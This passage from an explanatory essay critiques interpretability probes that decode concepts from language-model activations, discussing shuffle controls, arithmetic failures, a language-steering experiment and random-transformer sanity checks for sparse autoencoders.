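Bronzini and colleagues report two controls, both on Llama 3.1-8B. When they shuffled the activations, the probe found the missing word only 8% of the time. When they unbound the codes with concepts unrelated to the prompt, it found the word 10% of the time. So the probe depends on real activations and on the right cue. But a network that detected "Mexico" and retrieved "peso" from a lookup table would also score low on both controls, because shuffling also destroys the information about Mexico.

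They say they couldn't measure how well their precautions work. They also found some direct signs of memorised pairs. In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a word paired with one of the prompt's words in a different kind of analogy, as if it had answered a question about Australia's capital with "English".

The failures on arithmetic also fit this explanation. For prompts such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", the probe found no concepts in 88% of cases for Llama 4 Scout and 91% for OLMo-2, compared with 1 to 2% for most grammatical analogies. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that the models lack rich representations for such tasks because number analogies are rare in their training data. But the codebook gives 196 and 197 unrelated random vectors, so the probe's network can't learn doubling as a general rule and has to learn the vector for each answer. The probe was trained on 2,918 examples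 of doubling and 29 of cubing, while the largest category, countries and capitals, had 21,801.

A stricter control would assign each country a fixed, arbitrary word and train a second network to return it. If that network returned the word assigned to "Mexico" as often as the original network returns "peso", the original's success wouldn't show that the language model had represented the answer.

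### Questions, steering and causes

In another experiment, Bronzini and colleagues trained new encoders on questions from a reading test, using codes that bundled each question's main concepts without binding. The average cosine was 0.53 for Llama 3.1-8B, against 0.24 with shuffled activations. After the model had written its answer, the concepts the probe found were less similar to the question than before, by 4.8% over all questions and by 8.0% for those it got wrong. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that Llama may go wrong by losing focus on the question. GPT-2-medium's wrong answers showed no such difference.

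They describe these results as observational. Their network converts activations into codes but not codes into activations, so researchers can't edit a code and put it back into the model. They say this "inherently precludes causal validation".

A preliminary steering experiment changed the language of the model's output by editing its activations. A network first learned to turn activations into a code for the text's language and then back into activations, which gave a vector for each of eight languages. Removing the original language's vector from the residual stream and adding another's made the model continue in the intended language in 20 to 96% of cases, depending on the language pair. In the paper's example, a French sentence fragment about a place in Utah led to a Spanish sentence about a village on the Costa del Sol, so the subject changed along with the language.

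The experiment shows that the decoded vectors can influence a model. It doesn't test binding, because each code stood for a single concept. Nadaf's task vectors steered models too, but they used no symbolic code.

### The control with untrained transformers

Another check is to apply the same method to an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model then described each feature from the texts that activated it, and they measured how well the description predicted where else the feature was active.

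In many settings, random and trained models had similar scores, particularly the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector. A random network still preserves information about its input tokens, which is enough to produce features with accurate descriptions, such as "active on this word". However, features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random ones.

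Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model but froze parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, so a successful edit doesn't guarantee that a method has found the model's own features. On artificial data with known features, three of four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

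The same control would also help test symbolic codes. An untrained GPT-2-medium hasn't learned that Mexico's currency is the peso, but its attention heads still mix traces of "Mexico" and "krone" into the last position. If a probe trained on its activations found "peso" much more than 8% of the time, the probe's network must have supplied the link. For tensor product fits, an untrained model would show how much of the R² comes just from attention adding up the words. The replacement experiments with GPT-OSS-20B depend less on this control, because they measure whether the model still gives the right answer, and an untrained model wouldn't give it in the first place.
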